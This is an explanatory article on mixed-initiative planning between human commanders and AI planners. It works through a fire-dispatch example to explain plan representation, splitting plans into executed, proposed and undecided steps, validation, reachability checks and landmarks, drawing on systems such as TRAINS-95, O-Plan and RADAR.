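# Mixed-initiative planning between humans and AI: how dividing the work of planning affects reliability

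## Commanders, planners and shared plans

In mixed-initiative planning, a person and a computer program build one plan together, and either may add to it, change it or point out possible problems. The person is the commander, who answers for the plan and decides which of its steps to carry out. The planner is the software, which checks plans, completes them or proposes new ones. Researchers have built such pairings for train routing, evacuations, firefighting and the daily work of Mars rovers. The usual reason for sharing the work is that a large plan has too many details for a person to track, while the person knows things about the situation that nobody has written down for the software.

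A plan can fail in ways that neither the human nor the AI notices while drafting it, so reliability matters most. This is how often the plan reaches its goal when people carry it out in the real world, and not only in the planner's description of the world. Who drafts which steps, and who checks them, can raise or lower reliability.

### How a planner describes the world

The standard definitions appear in a textbook, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. An action *a* comes with a list of conditions, pre(*a*), which must hold before anyone can take it. It also has effects, which come in two lists: the facts it makes true, adds(*a*), and the facts it makes false, dels(*a*). The action is possible in a state *s* when every one of its conditions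 is in *s*, that is, when pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*. Taking it produces a new state:

*s′* = (*s* \ dels(*a*)) ∪ adds(*a*)

In words: strike out what the action makes false, then write in what it makes true.

The domain model is the planner's description of the possible actions, with their conditions and effects. A planning problem consists of a domain model, a starting state and a goal, which is a set of facts that must hold at the end (other facts may be true or false). A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action's conditions hold when the action is taken and the final state contains the goal. Each action has a cost, and a plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs. A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan costs less. A partial plan does not yet reach the goal because some of its steps are missing.

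### A fire and two stations

All the checks and methods that follow use the same small example. A building is on fire. Station A has one big fire engine, a1. Station M has two, m1 and m2, as well as the rescuers. The goal is to put out the fire and evacuate the building. Every action has a cost of 1.

| Action | Conditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Notify Station A | none | Station A has notice |
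| Notify Station M | none | Station M has notice |
| Send a1 | Station A has notice; a1 is at Station A | a1 is on site and no longer at Station A |
| Send m1 (likewise m2) | Station M has notice; the engine is at Station M | the engine is on site and no longer at Station M |
| Send the rescuers | Station M has notice; the rescuers are at Station M | the rescuers are on site and no longer at Station M |
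| Extinguish | at least two big engines are on site | the fire is out |
| Evacuate | the rescuers are on site | the building is evacuated |

"At least two engines" can't be written as a single plain list of facts, so a planner that accepts only such lists can represent *extinguish* as three separate actions, one for each pair of engines.

At the start, only four facts hold, which place each of the three engines and the rescuers at their stations. The commander cannot send m1 until Station M has been notified. Sending m1 then replaces "m1 is at Station M" with "m1 is on site". A valid plan has six steps: notify M, send m1, send m2, extinguish, send the rescuers, evacuate. No shorter plan works, because every plan must send two engines and the rescuers, include *extinguish* and *evacuate*, and notify Station M before the rescuers can leave. A plan that uses a1 in place of m2 is also valid but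 takes seven steps, since Station A needs its own notification. The optimal plan is not unique, because the five steps after notifying M can follow in any of twenty orders. The model does not rank these orders, although a commander with people trapped upstairs would strongly prefer some of them.

The rules simplify those of RADAR, a decision-support system for fire commanders. *RADAR* (Grover, Sengupta and colleagues, 2020) sets its demonstration in Tempe, Arizona, where engines are at one station and rescuers at another, and the commander must alert a station's fire chief before deploying its engines or rescuers. *Proactive Decision Support using Automated Planning* (Vadlamudi, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier version that also had police, medical and transport authorities and two sizes of fire. A small fire needed engines of either size, while a big one needed both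 big engines and rescuers.

If the model leaves something out, a valid plan may not be reliable. Grover and colleagues give the example of calling an ambulance to a site, which requires that an ambulance is available at the hospital and that a road connects the hospital to the site. The fire problem above doesn't include roads, so a planner working from that table will accept as valid a plan that sends m1 down a closed street. It will also accept a plan that sends two engines to a fire that turns out to need three. An incomplete model can also rule out a plan that would work. If Station M would in practice send its engines on a radio call from the street, a plan without the notification would succeed even though the model treats it as invalid.

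The commander starts acting before the plan is complete. Midway through the incident, one part of the plan is already under way (π_e in RADAR's notation), another is only a proposal (π_h) and the rest is still undecided (π_s).

### What counts as mixed initiative

In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, Jiang and Arkin trace the term "mixed-initiative" to 1970, when Carbonell used it for a teaching program that held a dialogue with students. They say researchers have never agreed on a definition.

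Most definitions of mixed initiative focus on how people and computers contribute. In the introduction to Allen, Horvitz and colleagues' *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a set of essays, Marti Hearst calls it a flexible strategy in which each agent, human or computer, contributes what it is best suited to at the most appropriate time. James Allen, who worked on the TRAINS systems described below, adds that in the most general case the partners negotiate their roles as they work instead of fixing them in advance. Eric Horvitz, of Microsoft Research, stresses an efficient and natural interleaving of contributions from users and automated services.

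Jiang and Arkin find this too loose, because it defines neither what an "initiative" is nor who may take it. A system can count as mixed under such definitions even if the person can always take over from the machine but never the reverse. Under their stricter definition, written for teams of humans and robots, an initiative is mixed only when each member has the authority to step in and seize control of it. They apply this test separately to setting the goal, making the plan and carrying it out, so a team may share one of these and not the others.

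Suppose the commander proposes to send a1 and m1, and the planner finds the cheaper plan with m1 and m2. Under the loose definitions, the planner only needs to be able to offer its plan at a useful moment. Under the strict one, it would need the authority to replace the commander's plan with its own, which a fire service seems unlikely to grant while the commander still answers for the result. The loose definition at the head of this section requires that both sides can change or question the plan, and leaves the final decision with the commander. Much of what the planning literature calls mixed-initiative would fail Jiang and Arkin's test.

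### Sharing the search: TRAINS-95 and O-Plan

*TRAINS-95*, built at the University of Rochester, shows what researchers first had in mind for mixed-initiative planning (Ferguson, Allen and Miller, 1996). It was an assistant for a manager who had to route trains between cities in eastern North America. The manager could speak, type or point at a map. Ferguson, Allen and Miller used "mixed-initiative" to mean that the person and the system were roughly equal in the dialogue, each doing what it did best.

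They modelled the work as a loop in which the partners settle on a goal, gather constraints on the solution, produce a concrete plan as soon as they can, and then criticise it. In one recorded session, the manager asked to send the trains from Chicago to Detroit. The system drew a route through Toledo and warned that bad weather there would cause a five-hour delay, which the manager accepted. For the next route, from Atlanta to Syracuse, the system had no proposal and asked the manager for one. The manager named two cities to pass through, then changed the route after learning that construction was holding up traffic at Cincinnati.

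The system had to ask because Ferguson and colleagues had deliberately weakened its route planner. The planner could handle only stretches of fewer than four hops, and it chose among the possible paths at random. A perfect route planner for so simple a map would have been easy to write, but it would have left the manager with nothing to do. The routing task was completed in 73 of 80 sessions, which is impressive for newcomers with two minutes of video training and a speech recogniser that got about a quarter of the words wrong. This shows that people could plan by talking to the system. It cannot show that people and the system together made better plans than good software would have made alone, because the experimenters had left such software out.

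They argued that the person would remain necessary because even a perfect route planner would solve only part of the problem. In an hour of recorded conversation between two people solving such problems, only 23% of the utterances suggested courses of action, while 25% evaluated and compared options and 13% established the current situation. Ferguson and colleagues also held that, in realistic settings, the starting situation is never fully known, and the manager's goals change and are hard to write down.

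O-Plan, at the University of Edinburgh, addressed the same difficulty through the plan itself. The project ran from 1984 to 1999, and its applications included civilian evacuation, crisis response and military logistics, according to *O-Plan* (2014), a summary by AIAI, the institute that built it. The US defence research agency DARPA and the US Air Force's Rome Laboratory paid for the later work. In O-Plan, a plan is a set of constraints on what may happen, and planning means adding or relaxing constraints. The user and the software work from a shared agenda of open issues, and either can leave an item there for the other. Tate wrote in *Mixed Initiative Planning in O-Plan* that neither is "in charge" as far as the architecture goes. The same architecture could support a user who drafts the plan and leaves the details to the software, or software that drafts everything and occasionally asks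 the user for a decision.

Someone must still decide who may do what, and *Multi-agent Planning via Mutually Constraining the Space of Behaviour* (Tate, 1997) proposed making this explicit. The commander would authorise the planner to work on a given phase of a given option, down to a given level of detail. The planner would stop at that level and leave the remaining issues on the agenda. The commander would authorise execution separately for each phase, so in the fire problem a commander could order the engines out while the evacuation was still under discussion. Much of this was still a design. In 1997, the user used a simple menu to tell O-Plan when it could plan.

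### RADAR and the reversal of roles

*Human-in-the-Loop Planning & Decision Support* (Kambhampati and Talamadupula, 2015) attributes at least some of that decade's interest in human help to slow planners, which needed people as a "crutch" to guide their search. Researchers then spent about fifteen years making planners faster. Interest in human involvement returned when they saw that many tasks need a person even if the planner is fast.

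This history comes from one laboratory, led by Subbarao Kambhampati, who also co-wrote the papers presenting RADAR as the next step. The history fits TRAINS-95 only in part. Grover and colleagues class TRAINS with MAPGEN, NASA's planner for Mars rovers, as systems in which the software leads the planning and people advise it. The software did draw the routes in TRAINS-95, but the manager set the goals and accepted or rejected each route. Ferguson and colleagues had also already argued that faster search would not remove the need for a person.

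RADAR changed who drafts the plan. The commander writes it, and the software raises alerts and offers suggestions that the commander may ignore. Vadlamudi and colleagues at Arizona State University, funded by the US Office of Naval Research, called it a "reverse mixed initiative planner". They gave two reasons for having the commander write the plan. The first is that a complete model of the world is very hard to write, so nobody can fully rely on a plan that software generates from one; carrying it out might miss the goal or do harm. The second is that the commander may have to answer for the result, and so needs to keep control. Chakraborti (2016), in *Planning for Symbiotic Action*, described the software's job as interpretation and steering. The software should work out what the people are trying to do, then check and refine their plan while respecting their authority.

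Even in this arrangement, the software sometimes intervenes. In one of the 2016 demonstrations, the commander tries to dispatch big engines that the station does not have, and the system blocks the step until the commander requests more.

*RADAR* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2017) assumed an expert user, a commander who shares a detailed model of the domain with the software. Such a commander knows the rules of firefighting but under pressure may lose track of which stations have been notified and how many engines are left. By 2020 the group had narrowed its focus to settings with well-defined protocols, where a good model is easier to build. This makes the software's alerts more trustworthy, but it also moves away from the first of the two reasons for building RADAR, because the case for leaving the drafting to a person is strongest where the model is poor. The software's checks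 are also poor in those settings. RADAR was never used in a real fire, and the 2020 version took in no live data and had no connection for sending orders.

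## Splitting a plan into executed, proposed and undecided steps

Grover and colleagues write a plan in progress as three stretches, one after another:

π = π_e ∘ π_h ∘ π_s

The sign ∘ means "followed by". The executed part, π_e, holds the steps the commander has already ordered crews to carry out. The proposed part, π_h, holds the steps the commander has proposed but not yet ordered. The undecided part, π_s, holds whatever the plan still needs to reach the goal. At the start of an incident the whole plan is undecided, and the boundaries between the parts move with every proposal and order.

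Suppose the fire commander has notified Station A and sent a1, and now proposes to send m1 and extinguish the fire.

| Part | Steps | What the commander can do | What the planner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed | notify Station A, send a1 | respond with further orders | nothing; it must keep these steps |
| Proposed | send m1, extinguish | change, drop or order them | point out errors and offer repairs, which the commander can undo |
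| Undecided | notify Station M, send the rescuers, evacuate | accept, reject or replace suggestions | suggest steps |

The executed part affects planning only through the state it leaves behind. Here that state has five facts: Station A has notice, a1 is on site, and m1, m2 and the rescuers are at Station M. Planning can start afresh from those facts. This is why Grover and colleagues treat mistakes in the executed and proposed parts differently. The planner can point out an error in the commander's proposal before anyone acts on it, but if an order already sent turns out to be wrong, the planner can only plan from the result.

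### Missing steps between proposed ones

The formula doesn't quite fit this example. Station M must be notified before m1 is sent, and nobody has notified it yet. If all the undecided steps come after all the proposed ones, the notification comes too late. Grover and colleagues call π_s, the undecided part, a "suffix", but RADAR's repair function is more flexible than that, since it keeps the commander's steps in order and inserts the missing ones between them.

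A version that fits lets undecided steps go anywhere after the executed part:

π = π_e ∘ u₀ ∘ h₁ ∘ u₁ ∘ h₂ ∘ … ∘ hₙ ∘ uₙ

Here h₁ to hₙ are the commander's proposed steps in their original order. Each *u* is a run of undecided steps, which may be empty, and π_s is all of these runs together. The original formula is the special case in which every run except the last is empty. In the fire problem, u₀ is "notify Station M", h₁ is "send m1", u₁ is empty, h₂ is "extinguish", and u₂ is "send the rescuers, evacuate". Including the two executed steps, the plan has seven steps.

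Other completions of the same length put the rescuers earlier. Once Station M has notice, the four remaining steps can be done in six orders, since m1 must come before the extinguishing and the rescuers before the evacuation. In one of these, the building is empty before m1 leaves its station. All six fit the commander's proposal and are equally long, so the order of the steps is also undecided, and a planner that displays only one completion has in effect picked an order for the commander.

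### Constraints, sketches and partial orders

Planning researchers have described unfinished plans in other ways, some of which can express things that the three-part split cannot.

O-Plan, the Edinburgh system, builds a plan from constraints, which in Tate's account cover matters such as time, resources and authority. A fire commander using such a system could require one engine from Station M without choosing between m1 and m2. The three-part split has no place for that decision, because it lists particular steps. When a user narrows a choice, O-Plan is also meant to keep the excluded options as a separate alternative, so the user can return to them until a crew has acted on the decision. The split exists to mark that point.

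A plan sketch is a rough outline of a plan. The idea goes back to Myers's *Abductive Completion of Plan Sketches*, which presented software that guessed the user's goals from a sketch and then filled in a plan to match. Early work assumed that every sketch had at least one legal completion. *A Mixed-initiative Framework for Robust Plan Sketching* (Myers, Jarvis and colleagues, 2003) dropped that assumption and dealt with two kinds of fault: actions whose conditions do not hold, and extraneous actions.

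PASSAT was built with special operations missions in mind. *Mixed-initiative Planning in PASSAT*, by Myers, Jarvis and colleagues, describes a sketch as a collection of tasks that may be only partly specified and may sit at different levels of detail, so "deal with the fire" could stand beside "send m1". RADAR's proposed part is more exact because it is a sequence of specific actions. PASSAT judges whether a sketch is legal by comparing it with templates, which are standard ways of breaking a task into smaller ones, so a step that no template provides for can be a fault. In the fire problem, by contrast, sending m2 as a third engine leaves the plan valid and only adds 1 to its cost.

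Like a sketch, the proposed part of a plan may have no legal completion. Suppose that a1 has gone out and the commander now proposes to send a1 again. The fire model contains no action that returns an engine to its station, so no plan can include the second dispatch. PASSAT handles such a fault by identifying the problem and possible repairs and letting the person choose among them. The person may also tell the system to disregard a constraint, perhaps because they have more recent information or because the constraint is too strict for the situation. If a1 has driven back to refill its tank, the commander is right and the planner's state is out of date. A user can revise all of a sketch because nobody has acted on it, but a commander who has sent a1 can revise only what comes afterwards.

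A third description leaves the order of the steps open. *RADAR-X* (2020), an extension of RADAR, uses "partial plan" for a set of actions with ordering constraints, which together represent a set of possible solutions. A partly ordered plan may have no steps missing, as in the six-step fire plan. After the commander notifies Station M, each engine must leave before the extinguishing, and the rescuers must leave before the evacuation. These rules allow twenty different orders. Leaving the order open is also useful when several crews or robot arms can work at the same time. *BiPOP* (2026) plans for a two-armed robot, running independent one-armed actions in parallel and ordering only those that depend on each other. When a person carries out the plan one step at a time, however, the software has to put the steps in sequence to decide which comes next, which *User-Centered Planning* counts as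 part of executing a plan.

The three-part split also works for a partially ordered plan if each step is labelled as executed, proposed or undecided, instead of dividing a single sequence into consecutive parts. The rule that executed steps come first is then replaced by the rule that if a step has been executed, every step that had to precede it must have been executed too.

### What it costs to commit early

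The boundary between proposed and executed steps matters more than the one between undecided and proposed steps, because executing a step takes options away. Stone and Veloso, in *User-Guided Interleaving of Planning and Execution*, illustrate this with a driver who needs a route late at night, when the petrol stations have closed. The planner considers path X, works further ahead and discovers that it leads to a dead end. If the vehicle has not moved, the planner backtracks and tries path Y, having wasted only some computation. If the driver set off along X as soon as the planner suggested it, the vehicle may not have enough fuel to return.

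Stone and Veloso, then at Carnegie Mellon University, built this distinction into a planner called PRODIGY. It suggests steps that are ready, and the user decides whether to execute them. When the user says yes, PRODIGY rules out the alternatives to every choice that led to that step. It also begins to consider, but only as a last resort, actions it would normally discard that undo earlier effects.

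In the fire problem, the damage is small. The best plan from the start has six steps, but once the commander notifies Station A, every plan has at least seven in total. The notification causes all of this loss. Sending the engine adds nothing to it, because after the notification a plan that uses a1 is exactly as long as one that uses m2 instead. A commander who sees the notification as a harmless preliminary and the dispatch as the real decision is therefore wrong about both, at least by the model's count of steps.

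Waiting to act until planning is finished can also waste time. Stone and Veloso sketch a case in which planning fully and then carrying out six steps takes 12 units of time. Starting during planning cuts this to 9 if the early steps belong to the best plan. A bad start may lengthen the plan to eight steps and still finish in 11. The total may also reach 14 if the plan is longer and execution starts late. These timings are illustrative rather than measured, but they show that a plan with more steps can finish sooner.

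*A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues, 2023) treats the trade-off as a problem of choosing when to act to maximize the probability of finishing on time. In the model, a planner works on several unfinished plans at once, each with some opening steps already fixed. Executing a step rules out every plan that does not begin with the steps executed so far.

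In their example, a traveller must reach an airport terminal within 30 minutes. A train leaves in six minutes and takes 22, but the planner needs eight minutes to work out the rest of that route. There is a 0.2 probability that the route will also require a ten-minute bus ride, which would make it too slow. A taxi takes 22 minutes including the phone call, and payment takes either one minute or ten, with equal probability. Planning the taxi route takes either four minutes or eight, also with equal probability.

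A traveller who waits for a complete plan misses the train. The taxi works only if planning takes four minutes and payment takes one, so the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A traveller who may act earlier can spend four minutes planning the taxi route and take it if it works out. Otherwise, with probability 0.75, they board the train before its plan is complete and succeed with probability 0.8, which brings the total to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85. The numbers are invented to favour early action, and the result would change if the train usually needed the bus. A reversible step can also rule out other options. Someone who boards the train could ride back, but by then it would be too late for the taxi.

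Coles, Karpas and colleagues (2024), in *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks*, went further and let the planner send out steps on its own. They warn that a wrong decision to send a step "can frequently be fatal". Their planner therefore sends a step only after exploring a minimum number of plans that begin with it, and only if the estimated gain in the chance of success exceeds a set threshold. They tested it on logistics problems for one, two and three robots, varying how much computing the planner could do per second. When computing was slow and deadlines were tight, it solved more problems than a planner that had to finish its plan first. The advantage shrank as computing became faster, and they thought that finishing the plan first might well be better if computing were fast enough.

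This supports giving orders early when time is short, as it often is in a fire, but it doesn't settle who should give them. Stone and Veloso left the choice to the user because a person may know which steps are reversible when the planner doesn't. RADAR also leaves it to the user, since only the commander can move a step into the executed part.

Executing a step before the plan is complete can also provide missing information. In Stone and Veloso's luggage example, a planner must load three objects into containers without information about their size. If it plans everything in advance, it assigns all three to the first container, and loading fails at the second object. If the user has the first object loaded during planning, the result shows that the container is full, and the planner assigns the other two to the second container. More computation would not have helped, because the domain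 model did not contain the missing information.

### Orders recalled, under way or unconfirmed

A commander can often recall an engine that has just left, but it is clearest to keep the original order in the executed part of the plan and treat the recall as a new action, with its own conditions, effects and cost. The recall starts as a proposal, like any other step. If recalling a1 costs 1, a commander who notifies Station A, sends a1, recalls it and then falls back on the six-step plan reaches a total cost of 9, compared with 7 if a1 had been used.

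The cost of a recall also depends on timing. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) illustrates this with a shopping agent. To undo an order that hasn't shipped, the agent cancels it, searches for the item again and puts it back in the cart, at a total cost of 3. After shipping, the agent has to return the item first, and the total is 12. Both figures are best-case costs. The item may sell out while the agent is adding it to the cart, which sends the agent back to searching. This can happen any number of times, so the worst-case cost has no limit.

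Canonaco and colleagues suggest that software agents seek human approval before taking an action whose worst-case recovery cost has no acceptable limit. In a system like RADAR, the commander already approves every order, but the planner could use the same measure to mark proposed steps that would be hard to undo. The warning would have to come while the step was still only a proposal.

Steps that take time cause a different problem. In the fire table, "a1 is on site" becomes true as soon as the commander sends the engine, so a planner using the table would accept *extinguish* while both engines were still on their way. Planning languages with durations avoid this by separating the start of an action from its end. In one of them, *PDDL2.1* (2011), starting an action is a commitment to complete it. The executed part of the plan can therefore end partway through a1's journey, when the engine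 has left and has not arrived but its arrival is no longer a matter of choice.

That commitment is stricter than real operations need. In *Replanning for Situated Robots*, Cashmore, Coles and colleagues (2019) first made new plans around actions that a robot could not interrupt. They then added "bail out" actions, which describe the possible ways to break off an action already under way. Their method discards the rest of the old plan. That may be acceptable for a robot, but it would also discard a commander's own proposals.

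The split may also change while the planner is computing. The commander asks for a repair, sends m1 before the answer arrives, and receives a suggestion based on a proposal that has since been partly executed. Vijayakumar, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation*, handle a similar situation in robots that discover unexpected objects during a task. While the software works out the extra steps, the robot continues with pending actions that don't involve the same objects or places. The software does not count the effects of those actions until they occur. If one fails, it discards the correction and plans again from the failure. Otherwise it fits the new steps into the rest of the plan, immediately or later, depending on their urgency. The full system completed 92.1% of its simulated tasks, but that figure does not isolate the effect of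 this rule.

The result of an order may also be unknown. Suppose a1 left some time ago and its crew has not reported. Grover and colleagues plan from the state the model predicts after the executed steps, in which a1 is on site. Stone and Veloso assume that sensing is correct, which they consider reasonable because the user can be the sensor. But a commander who has lost radio contact with a1 cannot tell the planner whether it has arrived.

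Engine a1 may or may not then be on site. If it is, five more steps will finish the job. A plan that sends m1 and m2 works either way but takes six steps. The commander could also send someone to look for a1, which would not put out any fire but would show whether the engine had arrived. To choose among these options, the commander has to know that the arrival is only a prediction. A record of the executed part should therefore show which effects someone has confirmed as well as which orders have gone out, because every later check of the plan starts from those effects.

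## Checking that the steps can be carried out and the goal can still be reached

A planner can run two yes-or-no checks on a partly built plan. Validation goes through the executed and proposed actions in order and tests whether each action's conditions hold at that point in the plan. A reachability check tests whether any sequence of further actions could still lead to the goal. The goal may be out of reach even if every step passes validation, and a plan that fails validation may work once someone adds the missing steps. Neither check estimates how likely the plan is to succeed, which requires other methods.

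### Stepping through the plan

The function δ(*s*, π) gives the state that results from carrying out the steps π in order from state *s*. It is undefined if an action's conditions don't hold when its turn comes. Validation means computing δ(*I*, π_e ∘ π_h), where *I* is the state at the start of the incident.

For the commander's half-built fire plan, the computation goes as follows:

| Step | Part | Conditions | Result |
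|---|---|---|---|
| Notify Station A | executed | none | Station A has notice |
| Send a1 | executed | Station A has notice; a1 is at Station A | a1 is on site |
| Send m1 | proposed | Station M has notice; m1 is at Station M | fails: Station M has no notice |
| Extinguish | proposed | at least two big engines are on site | fails: only a1 is on site |

The last failure happens because m1 cannot leave. If it could, two engines would be on site and the commander could order the fire put out.

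The best-known program for checking plans is VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004). They built it to check several thousand plans from an international planning competition, all written in PDDL, the standard language for domain models. They call a plan executable if each action's conditions hold when its turn comes, and valid if it also reaches the goal. A half-built plan normally falls short of the goal, so a commander midway through drafting needs to know whether it is executable. Grover and colleagues kept the two tests separate in iPass, a course-planning tool for students. One button showed only whether the plan met every graduation requirement. Another showed which condition had failed, for example a computer organisation course that the student had to complete before a graduate course in artificial intelligence.

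VAL's simplest output also amounts to yes or no. For plans that people write, Howey and colleagues added advice on what would have to change. If the failed condition is a single fact, the advice is to make that fact true. For m1, the fact is "Station M has notice". If the condition has several parts, the advice is a list, and the user must satisfy every item if the parts are joined by "and" but only one if they are joined by "or". *Extinguish* accepts any of three pairs of engines, so if only a1 were on site, the advice would be to get m1 there, or m2, or both. The last option is superfluous, but the rule generates it because m1 and m2 are one of the three pairs.

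The advice names missing facts but not which actions should supply them, and it ignores any problems those actions might cause elsewhere in the plan. In *Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2005), other software used the advice to propose actions. The plans were for Beagle 2, a small lander that failed on arrival at Mars in December 2003. In the worked example, an operator wants microscope images of a rock nicknamed "peanuts". VAL finds that the microscope has not been focused and that the lander's arm is in the wrong place. The other software then proposes a focusing step and an arm movement.

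An added step had an unmet condition of its own. Howey and colleagues designed the software to leave that condition for the next round, so that the operator could accept, reject or change each repair before more repairs were built on it. An operator who accepted every repair got a second plan that was still flawed, because the new arm movement came too late.

Beagle 2 also shows why checking only the start and end of each step may not be enough. A battery charges and drains while an activity runs, and its charge must never drop below a minimum. Howey and colleagues give an abstract example of such a condition: *t*⁴ − 3*t* + 1 > 0 for all times *t* between 0 and 3. The expression equals 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but about −0.44 at *t* = 0.5. If it stood for the charge above the minimum, a checker that tested only the endpoints would accept a plan that lets the charge fall too low partway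 through. VAL has to find where such expressions cross zero, so it accepts only the kinds of equation it can solve.

### Flaws in proposals and flaws in orders

The commander can still correct "send m1" by notifying Station M first or dropping the step. An order that has already been sent can't be changed, even if it fails validation.

Suppose the commander radioed m1's crew directly, without notifying Station M, and the engine is now at the building. Validation still fails at "send m1" because the model rules that step out. The planner would normally replan from δ(*I*, π_e), but that state is now undefined. Someone has to tell the planner that m1 is on site and Station M has not been notified, and it can then continue from those facts. The mismatch also suggests that the domain model itself may be wrong.

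The opposite case is harder to notice. If a1 breaks down on the way, the executed part of the plan still passes validation, because every condition held when the commander gave the orders. Validation can reveal the problem only if someone reports the breakdown.

### Whether the goal is still within reach

Validation cannot distinguish a step that needs another action first from a step that can no longer be carried out. When the commander proposes to send m1, one required fact is missing, and a phone call would make it true. Sending a1 a second time also requires a missing fact ("a1 is at Station A"), but no action can make that one true. VAL's advice has the same form in both cases.

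Steps that pass validation can also lead to a dead end. Suppose m2 is in the repair shop when a second alarm comes in from a warehouse, and the model now includes an action that sends a1 to the warehouse, with the same conditions as sending it to the fire. The commander has notified Station A and proposes this action. Every condition holds, but the burning building needs two engines, and once a1 has gone, only m1 is left for it.

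A common way to catch this is to solve an easier version of the problem, in which actions make facts true but never make any false. In this relaxed version, an engine that leaves its station is on site and still at the station. The planner starts with the facts that hold now, adds the effects of every action whose conditions are among them, and repeats this until the goal appears or a round adds nothing new. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2004), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, call the resulting layers a relaxed planning graph. For the original fire problem, from the start, there are three rounds:

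| Round | Actions that become possible | Facts added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | notify Station A, notify Station M | both stations have notice |
| 2 | send a1, m1, m2 and the rescuers | all three engines and the rescuers are on site |
| 3 | extinguish, evacuate | the fire is out; the building is evacuated |

If the goal never appears, no plan exists, because any plan that worked in reality would also work in the relaxed version. Conditions and goals only require facts to be true, and the relaxed state always contains at least the facts of the real one. If a1 goes to the warehouse while m2 is under repair, the rounds never put a second engine at the building, so "the fire is out" never appears. The planner can then warn the commander while the dispatch is still a proposal.

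The relaxed test can also pass when no plan exists. Suppose the commander has not yet chosen, and the goal is to put out the fire, evacuate the building and have a1 at the warehouse. The building needs both working engines, a1 and m1, so a1 would have to be in two places. The relaxed version allows this because sending a1 to the building leaves "a1 is at Station A" true. The planner can then send a1 to the warehouse as well, and it reaches the whole goal in three rounds. The test fails only after a1 has gone to one place or the other, even though there were too few engines from the start.

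Grover and colleagues write that planning-graph techniques can readily detect an unreachable goal. This is true of many shortages, but the techniques miss some conflicts. The relaxed planning graph is a simplified version of the full one, which also tracks pairs of facts that cannot both hold. The full graph would detect a1's double booking, but it tracks only pairs. If three sites each needed an engine and only two engines were available, any two of the sites could have one, so the graph would show no conflict.

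### The cost of an answer

Validation is computationally easy because the plan already exists. *SAGE* (2026) puts a rule-based checker between a language model that plans tasks in a simulated environment and the simulator that carries them out. The checker has about 250 lines of hand-written rules, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the plan. The relaxed test is nearly as easy. Each round adds at least one fact or ends the test, so a problem with 12 facts, like the original fire problem, needs at most 12 rounds. The test's running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, a result that Hoffmann and colleagues trace to Bylander's work in 1994.

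Deciding whether a real plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Twelve true-or-false facts have 4,096 possible combinations, and sixty have more than 10¹⁸. Deciding whether a completion exists, meaning a full plan that keeps the commander's steps, is no easier in general, because if the commander hasn't proposed any steps yet, the planner faces an ordinary planning problem.

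Good planners often avoid the worst case. In a revised version of *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), the strongest conventional planner found plans for 234 of 360 difficult tasks, with a limit of 30 minutes for each. A commander using such a planner could get a plan, a proof that none exists, or no answer before time runs out. It would be a mistake to treat a timeout as proof that no plan exists. It seems sensible to run validation and the relaxed test after every change to the plan, and to run the full search in the background.

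### Landmarks

The relaxed test gives a single yes-or-no answer about the goal as a whole, but a commander would also like to know what any successful plan must include. Hoffmann and colleagues define a landmark as a fact that is true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. Facts that hold at the start and goal facts are trivially landmarks. An action landmark is an action that every such plan contains. A disjunctive landmark is a set of facts, at least one of which must become true, such as "m1 or m2 is on site".

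Deciding whether a given fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete as well, so planners settle for finding some of them. The procedure of Hoffmann and colleagues has two stages:

1. Start from the goal facts and work backwards. For each fact that doesn't hold yet, take the actions that could achieve it earliest in the relaxed planning graph, and find the conditions that all of them share. Those conditions become candidates, and the planner treats them in the same way.
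2. Test each candidate. Remove every action that makes it true and run the relaxed test again. If the goal is now unreachable, the candidate is a landmark. Otherwise, discard it.

The testing stage is necessary because the backward stage considers only the earliest actions. In the paper's example, a traveller can go from city A to city D through E, or by a longer route through B and C. The relaxed graph reaches D through E first, so E becomes a candidate. The traveller can still reach D by the longer route if there is no road into E, so the test removes E from the candidates.

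In the fire problem, "the building is evacuated" requires *evacuate*, which requires the rescuers on site, which requires that Station M has notice. The facts about the rescuers and Station M both pass the test. If the planner removes *notify Station M*, only a1 reaches the building, and neither part of the goal can be reached. Working backward from "the fire is out" yields no further candidates, because the three versions of *extinguish* use different pairs of engines and have no condition in common. "A1 is on site" is not a landmark, since m1 and m2 can put out the fire without a1.

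So the backward stage finds nothing about engines, although the goal restricts them. Richter and Westphal's planner LAMA, described in *The LAMA Planner* (2010), can find this restriction by building disjunctive landmarks. It builds each one by taking one condition from every action that could achieve a fact for the first time. For the three pairs, this gives "a1 or m1 is on site", "a1 or m2 is on site" and "m1 or m2 is on site". Together they require at least two engines on site, and the last one alone means Station M must send an engine whatever the commander decides about a1.

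As a result, the backward stage can also miss landmarks. Suppose the building is empty and the goal is only to put out the fire. Station M must still have notice, since any two engines include one of its own, but the backward stage never considers this fact. A planner can find it by applying the relaxed test to every fact in the problem, the exhaustive method used in *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* (2023). RADAR uses Zhu and Givan's 2003 method, which works forwards through the planning graph. It labels each action with everything its conditions required, and each fact with whatever all the ways of achieving it have in common. All three ways of putting out the fire involve notifying Station M, so that action is in the goal's label. The method yields action landmarks directly. In the full problem, these are notifying Station M, sending the rescuers and evacuating, plus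 *extinguish* if the model treats it as a single action.

Hoffmann and colleagues used landmarks to speed up planning software, while RADAR lists the remaining landmarks to show a person what the plan must still achieve. After the commander has notified Station A and sent a1, the list shows that Station M must be notified and that the rescuers and either m1 or m2 must reach the site.

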